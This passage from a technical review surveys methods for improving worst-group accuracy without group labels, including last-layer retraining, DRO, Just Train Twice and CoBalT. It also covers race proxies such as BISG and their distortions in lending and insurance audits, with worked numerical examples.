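LaBonte and colleagues also held out a random 5% of the training data, trained on the rest, and refitted the last layer on the held-out part with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 percentage points compared with class-balanced training on all the data, which was surprising because both parts had the same imbalance between groups. They called this a "free lunch" and left it unexplained. It would be useful to a company without group labels, because holding out a random sample doesn't require them.

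Two of them returned to the question in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). Their initial hypothesis involved *neural collapse*, in which the features of a class's training examples bunch around the class average late in training. The majority group dominates that average, so the final layer would end up suited to the majority. Held-out examples don't bunch this way. A new layer fitted to them by gradient descent should move towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which might treat the groups more equally.

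The evidence went against each part of this explanation. Hill and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between classes, which should approach zero if the features collapse. Computing this ratio exactly for an image network would have taken about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they devised an estimate that needs a few megabytes. On four benchmarks, the ratio dropped in the first few epochs and then levelled off, even when they trained for more than three times as long as usual. It also stayed within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data.

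The widest-margin boundary didn't explain the results either, since the retrained layer still hadn't reached it after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin was also a poor predictor of its accuracy. The correlation between the two was under 0.3 on Waterbirds, about 0.5 on CelebA and roughly zero on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation by controlling the balance of groups. They defined the *group ratio* as the size of the minority group divided by that of the majority group within each class. They removed examples to set this ratio to values from 0.05 to 1.0, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out data to the training data of the ordinarily trained networks.

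Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set. When the ratio was lower, retraining tended to reduce worst-group accuracy. The pattern was very regular on CivilComments and less so on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.0, so equal group sizes aren't always best.

The same explanation held when both sets had their natural rather than artificial imbalance. Without class balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference on each of the four benchmarks. The "free lunch" seems to have come largely from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during the original training by drawing rare outcomes more often, which can badly damage a network's worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer repaired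 that damage, but the retrained network rarely did better than one whose classes had been balanced well from the start.

### Balancing groups nobody can see

If a company's held-out data are a random sample of the population the network was trained on, their group ratio will be about the same as in the training data, and plain retraining should achieve little. Without group labels, the company can't calculate that ratio.

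Balancing the classes helps a minority group only if the group is unevenly spread across the outcomes. Blond men benefit because they belong to the rarer class. But if a minority makes up 10% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, it still makes up 10% of the data after balancing, regardless of the classifier's error rate for that group.

Class balancing is also harder with little data. The usual practice is to weight each class by the inverse of its size, so that a class with 20% of the examples counts four times as much per example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when the last layer has many features relative to the number of held-out examples. In their simplified model, which assumes normally distributed features and squared-error loss, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

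r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ),

where π is the share of the rarer class, r = (1 − π)/π is the usual weight, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With π = 0.2 and five examples per feature, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. With 2.5 examples per feature or fewer, no finite weight is enough. Their experiments with CelebA photographs showed the same tendency, with smaller samples needing larger weights.

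A more promising option is to look for held-out data in which the neglected group is probably more common than in the vendor's training data. This requires some knowledge of where the data come from, but no group labels. The parliamentary portraits in the 2018 comparison, for example, included a larger share of darker-skinned people than CelebA, which may partly explain why retraining worked so well there. A company whose customers differ from the vendor's training population could have the same advantage without planning it.

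### Suppressing a cue without retraining

It is also possible to use a network's internals without retraining anything. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for the spurious cue inside a frozen network and remove it from each new image's features. They need a held-out set with outcome labels but no group labels. For each class, the method works as follows:

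1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and record the features of each patch.
2. Break these features down into about ten recurring components, or "concepts", such as foliage or open water.
3. For each misclassified image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its features, and move the features in the direction that would correct the mistake.
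4. Score each concept by how often this step adds it to images that the network wrongly left out of the class, and how often it removes it from images wrongly put in.
5. Treat concepts that score above 0.55 as spurious. For each new image, subtract them from the features before the final layer computes its score.

Step 4 assumes that a waterbird mistaken for a landbird already looks like a waterbird, so the missing feature is usually the water. If the correction consistently adds water, the network has probably been using water to identify waterbirds.

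Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Removing the same number of concepts at random produced no improvement on Waterbirds and very erratic results on CelebA. Vitry and colleagues set the 0.55 threshold by checking concepts against the known backgrounds in Waterbirds. They reused it unchanged on CelebA, so CelebA is the better test of whether the method works without labels.

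On Waterbirds, the gradient method and deep feature reweighting each gained about 18 points. Deep feature reweighting reached 92.9%, compared with 63.8% for the gradient method, but it used a larger network, which started at 74.9%. CelebA allows a fairer comparison because both teams used a ResNet-50, a common image network, and started from similar accuracies. There the gradient method gained 10 points and deep feature reweighting gained 41.

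The gradient method did less well on CelebA partly because gender isn't confined to one part of a photograph. None of the concepts it found had a correlation above 0.4 with recorded gender. Most concerned hair length, lips, eye make-up or the background. The method gave mixed results on coloured digits. It sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy, perhaps because removing the colour also removed information about the digit's shape. Its output may be more useful for diagnosis, since an engineer can look at the patches and see what the network is responding to.

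### Queries, embeddings and weights

None of these papers tests a black-box corrector on the same benchmarks, so the advantage of having weights over query access alone must partly be inferred. A score combines the evidence from the bird and the background into one number. A corrector that receives only the score can't separate them, so it depends on a separate encoder. For everyday photographs, a public encoder may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and refitted only its last layer for a nine-category task. Training that layer on objects with random backgrounds made the network's predictions much less dependent on the background. A public encoder is less likely to have suitable features for chest X-rays or insurance claims.

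Embeddings would provide most of what last-layer retraining needs. The final layer takes the embedding as its input, so a customer who receives the vendor's embeddings can fit a new final layer without the weights. Deep feature reweighting and class-balanced retraining need only the embeddings from the model, while AFR also needs the original scores. SELF usually needs a copy of the network from early in training, which a vendor might not provide even if it shares the finished weights. A variant instead randomly switches off parts of the last layer and looks for predictions that change. It did about as well, with 92.3% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

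*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes MARLA, a method that a customer could run in the same way. MARLA keeps the original scores and adds a correction computed from the embedding, much as Multiaccuracy Boost does with features from a separate encoder. To limit overfitting, it restricts the correction to the few directions in which the embeddings of poorly predicted examples vary most. Without using group labels, even to choose settings, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. Without the restriction, it reached 82.0% on Waterbirds.

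Full weights add the ability to compute gradients and retrain deeper layers. Deeper retraining matters when the embedding lacks information the classifier needs, because no correction based on the embedding, including MARLA, can recover it. The company can also keep running the same version of the model, so a vendor's update can't make the correction obsolete.

### Spurious cues and demographic gaps

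Most of these benchmarks measure something different from the gaps in *Gender Shades*. Waterbirds involves no people. CivilComments groups comments by whether they mention an identity such as a religion or a race, not by who wrote them.

CelebA does record gender, but its groups combine gender with the correct label. Its worst-group accuracy before correction is the share of blond men whom the classifier recognises as blond, which is the true positive rate for men. That rate is relevant to equalized odds, but it is weak evidence about the error gap between men and women. Blond men are 180 of the 7,715 men in the test set, so misclassifying 96 of them adds only 1.2 percentage points to the error rate for men. Men's overall error rate could still be lower than women's.

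Last-layer retraining works well on these benchmarks because the network has already learned the right features but gives too much weight to a misleading one. A demographic gap can have the same cause, as when a classifier treats a suit as evidence that someone is a man. But retraining the last layer can't fix a gap that arises because the data contain less useful information about one group, or because the network never learned the features that matter for that group.

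Gourabathina and colleagues' clinical datasets are closer to the problem of demographic gaps. On intensive-care records, with groups defined by race and gender, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%, and AFR raised it to 74.2%. On records of heart patients, grouped by age and sex, ordinary training achieved 93.3%. MARLA reached 94.2%, a gain within the variation between runs, while AFR fell to 52.7% when its settings were chosen without group labels.

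## Using a model's mistakes in place of group labels

Many methods that train without group labels assume that the examples a model gets wrong tend to come from the groups it serves badly. They give those examples more weight and train again. A client with only query access can't apply these methods directly, because they retrain the model. But a client who fits a correction to the model's errors relies on much the same assumption.

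Whether the assumption holds depends partly on group sizes and error rates. A group's share of the errors is its share of the population multiplied by its error rate and divided by the overall error rate. In the earlier patient example, group B is 20% of the patients but has 52 of the 92 errors (57%), because its error rate is 2.8 times the overall rate. Any group with an above-average error rate is overrepresented among the errors, but a small group may still account for few of them. If B were only 2% of the patients, with the same error rates in both groups, it would have about 10% of the errors, and extra weight on the errors would go mostly to group A.

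### Distributionally robust optimisation

*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) finds this reasoning behind an influential method from Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They were worried about a feedback loop in which people who get poor results stop using a service, which leaves less data about them and makes the next model serve them even worse. To limit the loss of every group without knowing the groups, they used *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data:

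min over θ, max over Q, of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)], with D(Q‖P) ≤ r.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on example z, P is the distribution of the data and Q is a reweighted version of it. D is the chi-squared divergence, the average over P of (Q/P − 1)². If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the population, Hashimoto and colleagues set r = (1/α − 1)². Each group's distribution is then one of the permitted reweightings, so the group's average loss can't exceed the maximum. The method requires a value for α but no group labels.

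In practice, training minimises the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)², where ℓ is the loss on each example and η is a threshold. Examples with losses below η have no influence. With η = 0.95, this excludes a person whose correct answer received a probability of 0.9 (a loss of 0.11). The gradient for someone whose correct answer received 0.05 (a loss of 3.0) gets about eight times as much weight as the gradient for someone whose correct answer received 0.3 (a loss of 1.2).

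Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on an autocomplete system with 1,000 responses from crowd workers, who retyped tweets in either African-American or standard American English. For the African-American tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the other tweets.

The method guards against far more than real groups. With α = 0.1, the formula gives r = 81, but a group that makes up 10% of the data can be at a distance of at most 1/α − 1 = 9. A smaller radius wouldn't fix this, because the worst reweighting puts more weight on errors from every group. A simpler variant, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), minimises the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. With α = 0.2 in the patient example, the 200 people with the highest losses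 include all 92 errors, 40 of them from group A. The error rate among these 200 people is 46%, compared with 26% in group B.

Hashimoto and colleagues themselves called the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the groups implied by high losses may not be the ones that have faced discrimination.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid chasing isolated errors by giving weight only to errors that a simple function can locate. Multiaccuracy Boost's auditor does something similar, but here the result is a retrained model. A learner h and an adversary f take turns:

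min over h, max over f, of Σᵢ λᵢ · ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where λᵢ = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ).

The adversary gives each example a value between 0 and 1, based on its features and outcome label, and is trained to make the weighted loss as large as possible. The learner is then trained to reduce that loss. Adding 1 to each weight keeps every example in the loss. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets in the paper.

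Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from three datasets and chose all settings without group labels. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives the AUC of the worst-served group, with DRO's threshold chosen to maximize overall AUC.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
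| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains were small for the worst-served group but larger for the smallest group in Adult, whose score rose from 0.875 to 0.942. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the method did not help on COMPAS because the features in that dataset reveal less about group membership. A linear model predicted race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS and 90% on Adult. However, about 90% of the people in Kim and colleagues' version of Adult were white, so guessing "white" for everyone would have done as well. The adversary also gave high weights to all the high earners in Adult, including those the learner classified correctly, so the method was partly balancing the outcome classes.

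### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies in an *error set*, E.
3. Train a second network to minimise λ · Σ_E ℓ + Σ_(not E) ℓ, so that each example in E counts λ times.

Training of the first network has to stop early, because a large network can eventually fit every training example and leave the error set E empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the training data worked best.

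Worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, trained with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Newer methods have improved on these results. One is SPARE, which clusters examples early in training and, like Just Train Twice, needs group labels only for tuning. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists SPARE at 89.8% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA.

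On Waterbirds, the published rates imply that the error set, which received the extra weight, held about 257 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. More than half of the set was waterbirds on water, a group for which ordinary training was already 96.3% accurate on test images. When Liu and colleagues removed those images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they swapped every image in the set for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86%. The mix of groups therefore mattered much more than which particular images the network had misclassified. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so Just Train Twice also works partly by balancing the classes. On CivilComments, balancing the classes alone did about as well as Group DRO.

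Keeping the error set fixed also helped. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 77.1% to 88.6% when Liu and colleagues updated the set every 50 passes instead of every 10. CVaR chooses its examples again at every step, which may explain its smaller gains. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples CVaR emphasised, compared with 19% of the fixed error set.

### Wrong labels and hard cases

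A mislabelled example can look like a mistake even when the model is right. Suppose a random 10% of the outcome labels in the patient example are wrong. The classifier then appears to make about 174 errors instead of 92. In about 91 of those 174, the prediction is correct and the label is wrong. Group B's share of the apparent errors falls from 57% to 35%.

Lahoti and colleagues tested this on Adult by flipping a growing fraction of the training labels at random and measuring AUC for women on clean test data. Both DRO and adversarial reweighting got worse. The two methods performed almost equally until the fraction of wrong labels passed 20%, the value of α used for DRO, and then DRO's AUC dropped sharply. Random label errors follow no pattern in the features, so a simple adversary cannot easily single them out, while DRO responds to each high loss individually.

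A black-box auditor that averages residuals is similarly protected against random label errors. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a true probability p appears as 0.8p + 0.1. Fitting these noisy labels pulls scores towards 1/2 but doesn't move them across it. Kim and colleagues' faster auditor, which emphasises confident mistakes, is more vulnerable to them, because a wrong label on an easy case looks exactly like a confident mistake. Label errors concentrated in one group could mislead either auditor.

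Some correctly labelled examples are also impossible to classify from the available features. If 16 healthy patients in group B look the same as 64 ill ones, giving the healthy ones more weight lowers the scores of all 80. The model can trade false positives for false negatives, but it can't separate the two kinds of patient.

In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that weights should depend on more than the loss. Their method, *intrinsic reweighting*, computes which direction the model should change in to reduce the highest losses, and gives weight only to examples that move the model in that direction during training. An example with a small loss can therefore get a lot of weight, even when a badly misclassified one gets none. Li and colleagues compared the method with DRO, CVaR and *blind Pareto fairness*, which aims to improve the worst case for every sufficiently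 large group (Wang and colleagues).

Accuracy for the worst-served demographic group, in per cent:

| Method | Adult | Law School | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| CVaR | 69.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| Blind Pareto fairness | 76.9 | 75.9 | 56.4 | 90.3 |
| Intrinsic reweighting | 79.8 | 77.4 | 64.6 | 91.1 |

(CelebA's groups here combine gender and age, so the figures aren't comparable with those for blond men.)

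DRO did badly even on average, with an overall accuracy of 76.3% on Adult, about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small values of α, which permit extreme reweightings. Their comparison leaves out ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much the better methods improve on that baseline.

All four methods received the true share of the smallest group, which a company without group labels wouldn't know. Li and colleagues suggest estimating it with a survey that asks people whether they belong to the group. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and answer yes or no based on the second flip. If 30% of people answer yes, the estimated share is 2 × 0.30 − 0.5, or 10%. No one's answer reveals whether they belong to the group.

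Li and colleagues also tried removing outliers before reweighting, which generally helped. But this can backfire because members of a small minority may look like outliers too. Li and colleagues warn that this can happen when the method searches for outliers in small batches.

### How the settings get chosen

Just Train Twice does not use group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also measured the results of choosing settings by average accuracy instead, for Just Train Twice, CVaR and *Learning from Failure*. *Learning from Failure* trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and emphasises the examples that the biased network performs poorly on.

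Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, by the measure used to choose settings:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice loses 24 percentage points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Arefin and colleagues list 62.6% and 47.7% for ordinary training with no group labels at any stage, so the method would have done no better than ordinary training on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA.

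The drop makes sense because these methods give up some average accuracy to help the worst group. On CelebA, Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%. Choosing settings by average accuracy therefore tends to undo the method's effect. Liu and colleagues found that settings chosen this way usually had weaker regularisation and longer training.

### Choosing settings without group labels

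The simplest substitute is *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the outcome the model predicts worst. It requires only outcome labels. *Change is Hard* found it surprisingly effective in a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, with over 10,000 trained models. The measure suits CelebA, where the group with the lowest accuracy, blond men, belongs to the rarer class. It is less useful when the model predicts both outcomes poorly for a group.

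Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a deliberately biased classifier to choose the settings. They take an encoder trained without outcome labels, freeze it and fit a simple linear classifier to its features. They expect this classifier to rely on the spurious cue. They then sort the validation examples by true outcome y and biased prediction b, and calculate a candidate model's accuracy separately in each cell:

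score = (1/K²) · Σ over (y, b) of the accuracy in cell (y, b),

where K is the number of possible outcomes. With few outcomes, they use the lowest cell accuracy instead of the average. For Waterbirds, one cell contains the waterbirds that the biased classifier mistook for landbirds, most of which should be on land. A candidate that also relies on the background will do badly there.

During training, the method adds η · log p̂(y | b) to the new model's raw score for each outcome y, where p̂(y | b) estimates how often y occurs when the same biased classifier predicts b. This term already accounts for what the cue predicts, so the new model has to learn the rest. The method drops the term when classifying new examples.

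On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the validation score correlated with group-balanced test accuracy at 0.82. The correlation was 0.69 when Tsirigotis and colleagues trained the whole biased network on outcome labels, perhaps because such a network can fit all its training data and leave few mistakes to learn from.

Arefin and colleagues' method, CoBalT, infers groups from the images themselves. It divides each image into regions and clusters similar regions into "concepts", such as trees or water. It then trains a classifier on examples drawn evenly across concepts, balancing the outcomes within each concept as far as possible. It treats each combination of concept and outcome as an inferred group, and stops training when accuracy on the worst group is highest.

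Worst-group accuracy with no group labels in training or validation, in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Just Train Twice, tuned on average accuracy | 62.5 | 40.6 |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| CoBalT, stopped on average accuracy | 90.6 | 81.1 |
| CoBalT, stopped on inferred groups | 89.0 | 89.2 |

Using human group labels to decide when to stop training gave CoBalT 90.6% and 88.0%, so the inferred groups did about as well. These are large improvements on the label-free results from 2021. But both benchmarks have a strong, visible cue, and researchers have studied them for years. Arefin and colleagues think CoBalT is less helpful when the relevant concepts don't occupy separate parts of the image. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a table of loan applicants.

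Inferred groups can also be the wrong ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) labelled groups automatically with SpRAy, which clusters images by what the classifier responded to. On the Follicles dataset, validation results based on these labels had no meaningful relationship with test results, and choosing a model this way was little better than choosing at random. SpRAy may have found a different spurious cue from the one that mattered. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also tunes its method on inferred groups, so a company using it would need to check that those groups are relevant.

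Tuning on worst-group loss can also be unreliable when samples are small. In the experiments in *ShakyPrepend* (2026), it helped the worst group with 26,000 training examples, but with 260 it was so noisy that it sometimes left the worst group with a higher loss than tuning on total loss did. The choice of method can be unstable even with complete group labels. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used such labels to choose among five methods on US census data. Changing the random seed, which also changed the sample, led to a different choice in 53.8% of comparisons.

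### What overall loss can't show a black-box corrector

A black-box corrector is easier to tune than Just Train Twice. Multiaccuracy Boost and MCGrad both lower the average loss, so a client can use validation loss to decide when to stop without undoing the correction. But validation loss doesn't show which group has benefited.

Suppose the client has two possible corrections for the patient classifier. Each detects 20 of the 56 ill patients whom the original model missed and changes nothing else. One detects all 20 of the missed patients in group A, and the other detects 20 of the 36 missed patients in group B.

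| | Helps group A | Helps group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy on ill patients the original model missed | 36% | 36% |
| Error rate, group A | 2.5% | 5% |
| Error rate, group B | 26% | 16% |
| Error gap | 23.5 points | 11 points |

The client can calculate only the first three rows. The loss is also identical if the patients found by one correction have the same scores, before and after correction, as those found by the other. Looking at which patients' decisions changed would help only if those patients' other features were related to their group.

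## Predicting group membership from other data

A client without group labels can often predict a person's group from other data, such as a surname and address. This prediction is called a *proxy*. US regulators have used proxies to check lenders for racial discrimination, and researchers have used them to correct models. Proxies that are right about most people can still give an auditor misleading results if their mistakes are related to the outcome the auditor is measuring.

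### Combining a surname with an address

The best-known proxy for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of research on health disparities. It uses two kinds of census figures: the racial mix of people with each surname, and the way each racial group is spread across neighbourhoods. For someone with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

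P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′).

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g, and the sum runs over all groups.

A hypothetical city has 700,000 white residents, 200,000 Black residents and 100,000 others. One of its neighbourhoods has 350 white residents, 1,600 Black residents and 50 others. One resident of that neighbourhood has a surname whose bearers are 60% white, 35% Black and 5% other.

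| Group | Share of surname | Share of group living in the area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 350 / 700,000 = 0.0005 | 0.000300 | 9.6% |
| Black | 0.35 | 1,600 / 200,000 = 0.0080 | 0.002800 | 89.6% |
| Other | 0.05 | 50 / 100,000 = 0.0005 | 0.000025 | 0.8% |

The surname alone suggested a white person, and the address reverses that. In a neighbourhood with 1,900 white residents, 60 Black residents and 40 others, the same surname gives a 93% probability of being white. (Multiplying by the neighbourhood's own racial mix, 80% Black, would give only 72% in the first case. That would be a mistake, because the surname figures already reflect the size of each group.)

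A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name. Both versions assume that names and addresses are unrelated within a racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) say in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this assumption is often implausible, since relatives may share a surname and live near each other.

US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race except on mortgage applications, so the federal consumer finance regulator used BISG in a 2013 case against the car-loan company Ally. The case led to a $98 million fine and a long argument over whether the method exaggerates disparities. Similar testing may spread to insurance, where Colorado's regulator proposed in 2023 that life insurers use BIFSG every year to check their approvals and premiums for racial gaps.

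### Yes-or-no guesses and probabilities

An auditor can use BISG's probabilities to estimate the gap between groups in two ways. *Thresholding* assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.8, and drops everyone else. *Weighting* counts everyone partly in each group, so a person with a 70% probability of being white counts as 0.7 of a person in the white group.

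*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compares thresholding and weighting with an example of 200 loan applicants. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. If the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, it approves 70% of advantaged applicants and 30% of disadvantaged ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. Thresholding at 0.5 labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, so it gives a gap of 100 points, while weighting gives the correct 40.

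Weighting can also overestimate the gap. In another version of the example, the lender slightly favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood, approving 80% of them and 70% of the others in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points, but thresholding gives 46 and weighting gives 18.4.

Weighting is accurate only if group membership is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same proxy data. With enough data, its estimate for group u is off by

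−E[Cov(1(A = u), Y | Z)] / P(A = u),

where A is the true group, Y the outcome and Z the proxy data. An auditor who wants to compare approval rates can meet this condition by predicting the group from every feature the model uses, since those features then determine the model's decision. That doesn't work for error rates. Whether a decision is wrong also depends on the correct answer, which the features usually don't determine.

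In the patient example, suppose one neighbourhood has 700 patients from group A and 50 from group B, and another has 100 from group A and 150 from group B. Suppose also that each group's error rate is the same in both neighbourhoods.

| | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 5.0% | 26.0% | 21.0 points |
| Thresholding at 0.5 | 6.4% | 17.6% | 11.2 points |
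| Weighting | 7.8% | 14.8% | 7.0 points |

Both methods underestimate the gap here, and weighting gives an estimate only a third as large as the true gap. The proxy could still help the client who had to choose between two corrections with identical losses, one that helped group A and one that helped group B. The true gaps after correction were 23.5 and 11 points, and weighting would estimate them at 7.8 and 3.7. If errors within each group stay evenly spread across the neighbourhoods, the client would pick the right correction but badly underestimate the remaining gap.

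Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants had reported their race. The public records omit names, so the proxy was the racial mix of each applicant's census tract. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. The overstatement tended to grow with the cut-off. Of the Black applicants, a high cut-off keeps only those from heavily Black tracts, whose approval rates were lower than those of Black applicants elsewhere. A cut-off of 0.5 excluded 6.5% of all applicants, and a cut-off of 0.9 excluded 63%. Weighting understated the gaps because in most places white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

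The true gap lay between the two estimates for these mortgages, but both estimates were too low for the patients and too high in the second loan example. A proxy normally leaves a range of possible gaps, and comparing two estimates doesn't show the limits of that range.

### Proxy race in an audit of insurance premiums

Many audits use regression instead of comparing averages. They estimate how much a price differs by race after accounting for factors such as age, using predicted race in place of true race. Xin and colleagues tested this on 1,851,858 voters in North Carolina, where the public voter file includes names and self-reported race. They gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for people of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code, and used BIFSG to assign each voter to their most likely racial group.

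The proxy was right for 81% of voters, and 74% of those it labelled Black had reported being Black. But it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

Difference in monthly premium compared with white voters, in dollars:

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mislabelling alone | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
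| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

To isolate the effect of mislabelling, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their true racial group and then compared the proxy groups. The true Black average is $2.66 above the true white average. The voters labelled Black include many white voters, so their average is only $2.08 above the true white average, while the many Black voters among those labelled white raise that group's average to $0.37 above it. Mislabelling therefore shrinks the measured gap from $2.66 to $1.71.

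With the actual premiums, however, the proxy overstated the gap for Black voters by 29%. Both the proxy's mistakes and the premiums varied with geography. The proxy was more likely to label a white voter "Black" in a mostly Black ZIP code, where premiums tended to be higher for everyone. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond its share of the state's Black population, the proxy's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. (The paper defines this miscount with the opposite sign, but its statewide totals fit only this reading.) After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender and the income, poverty and unemployment of each ZIP code, the gap for Black voters was still larger with the proxy ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

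This dataset is close to a worst case for hard labels, because premiums could differ by race only through ZIP code, age and gender, and the proxy also used location. Weighting by probability should have done much better, because two voters with the same ZIP code, age group and gender had the same premium whatever their race, which nearly satisfies Chen and colleagues' condition. Xin and colleagues report results only for hard labels. An insurer's real prices would also vary with credit and driving history, so neither the hard-label result nor the expected advantage of weighting would necessarily carry over.

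### Correcting a model with noisy group labels

A client can also use guessed groups to fit a correction. Awasthi and colleagues studied this for the equalized-odds method, which changes some of a model's answers at random, with different probabilities for each group. They proved that fitting it on wrong group labels can't increase the gap in either true positive or false positive rates under two conditions:

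- Among people with the same true group and the same correct answer, the guessed group is unrelated to the model's prediction.
- For each correct answer, the shares of the two groups that the proxy mislabels add up to no more than 100%, and neither is 100% by itself.

Most proxies easily meet the limit on mislabelling. In the patient example, suppose a random 10% of each group has the wrong label. The classifier then seems to miss 26% of group B's ill patients instead of 36%, because some of group A's patients are labelled as group B. The method therefore makes a smaller change than it would with the true labels. The gap in missed cases falls from 31 percentage points to 10 instead of to zero, and the overall error rises to 20.5% instead of 26%. In most of their simulations, Awasthi and colleagues also found that correction with noisy labels produced less fairness than correction with true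 labels, but no more error.

The independence condition is harder to meet. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that it could hold for a lender that guesses race from surnames and creditworthiness from income. Adding addresses, as BISG does, makes independence much less plausible, because people of the same race in different neighbourhoods have different incomes. Even a moderate violation can leave the model less fair than it was before correction. When Awasthi and colleagues used the Adult income data and introduced errors in group membership only for people the model had misclassified, bias rose sharply at moderate noise levels.

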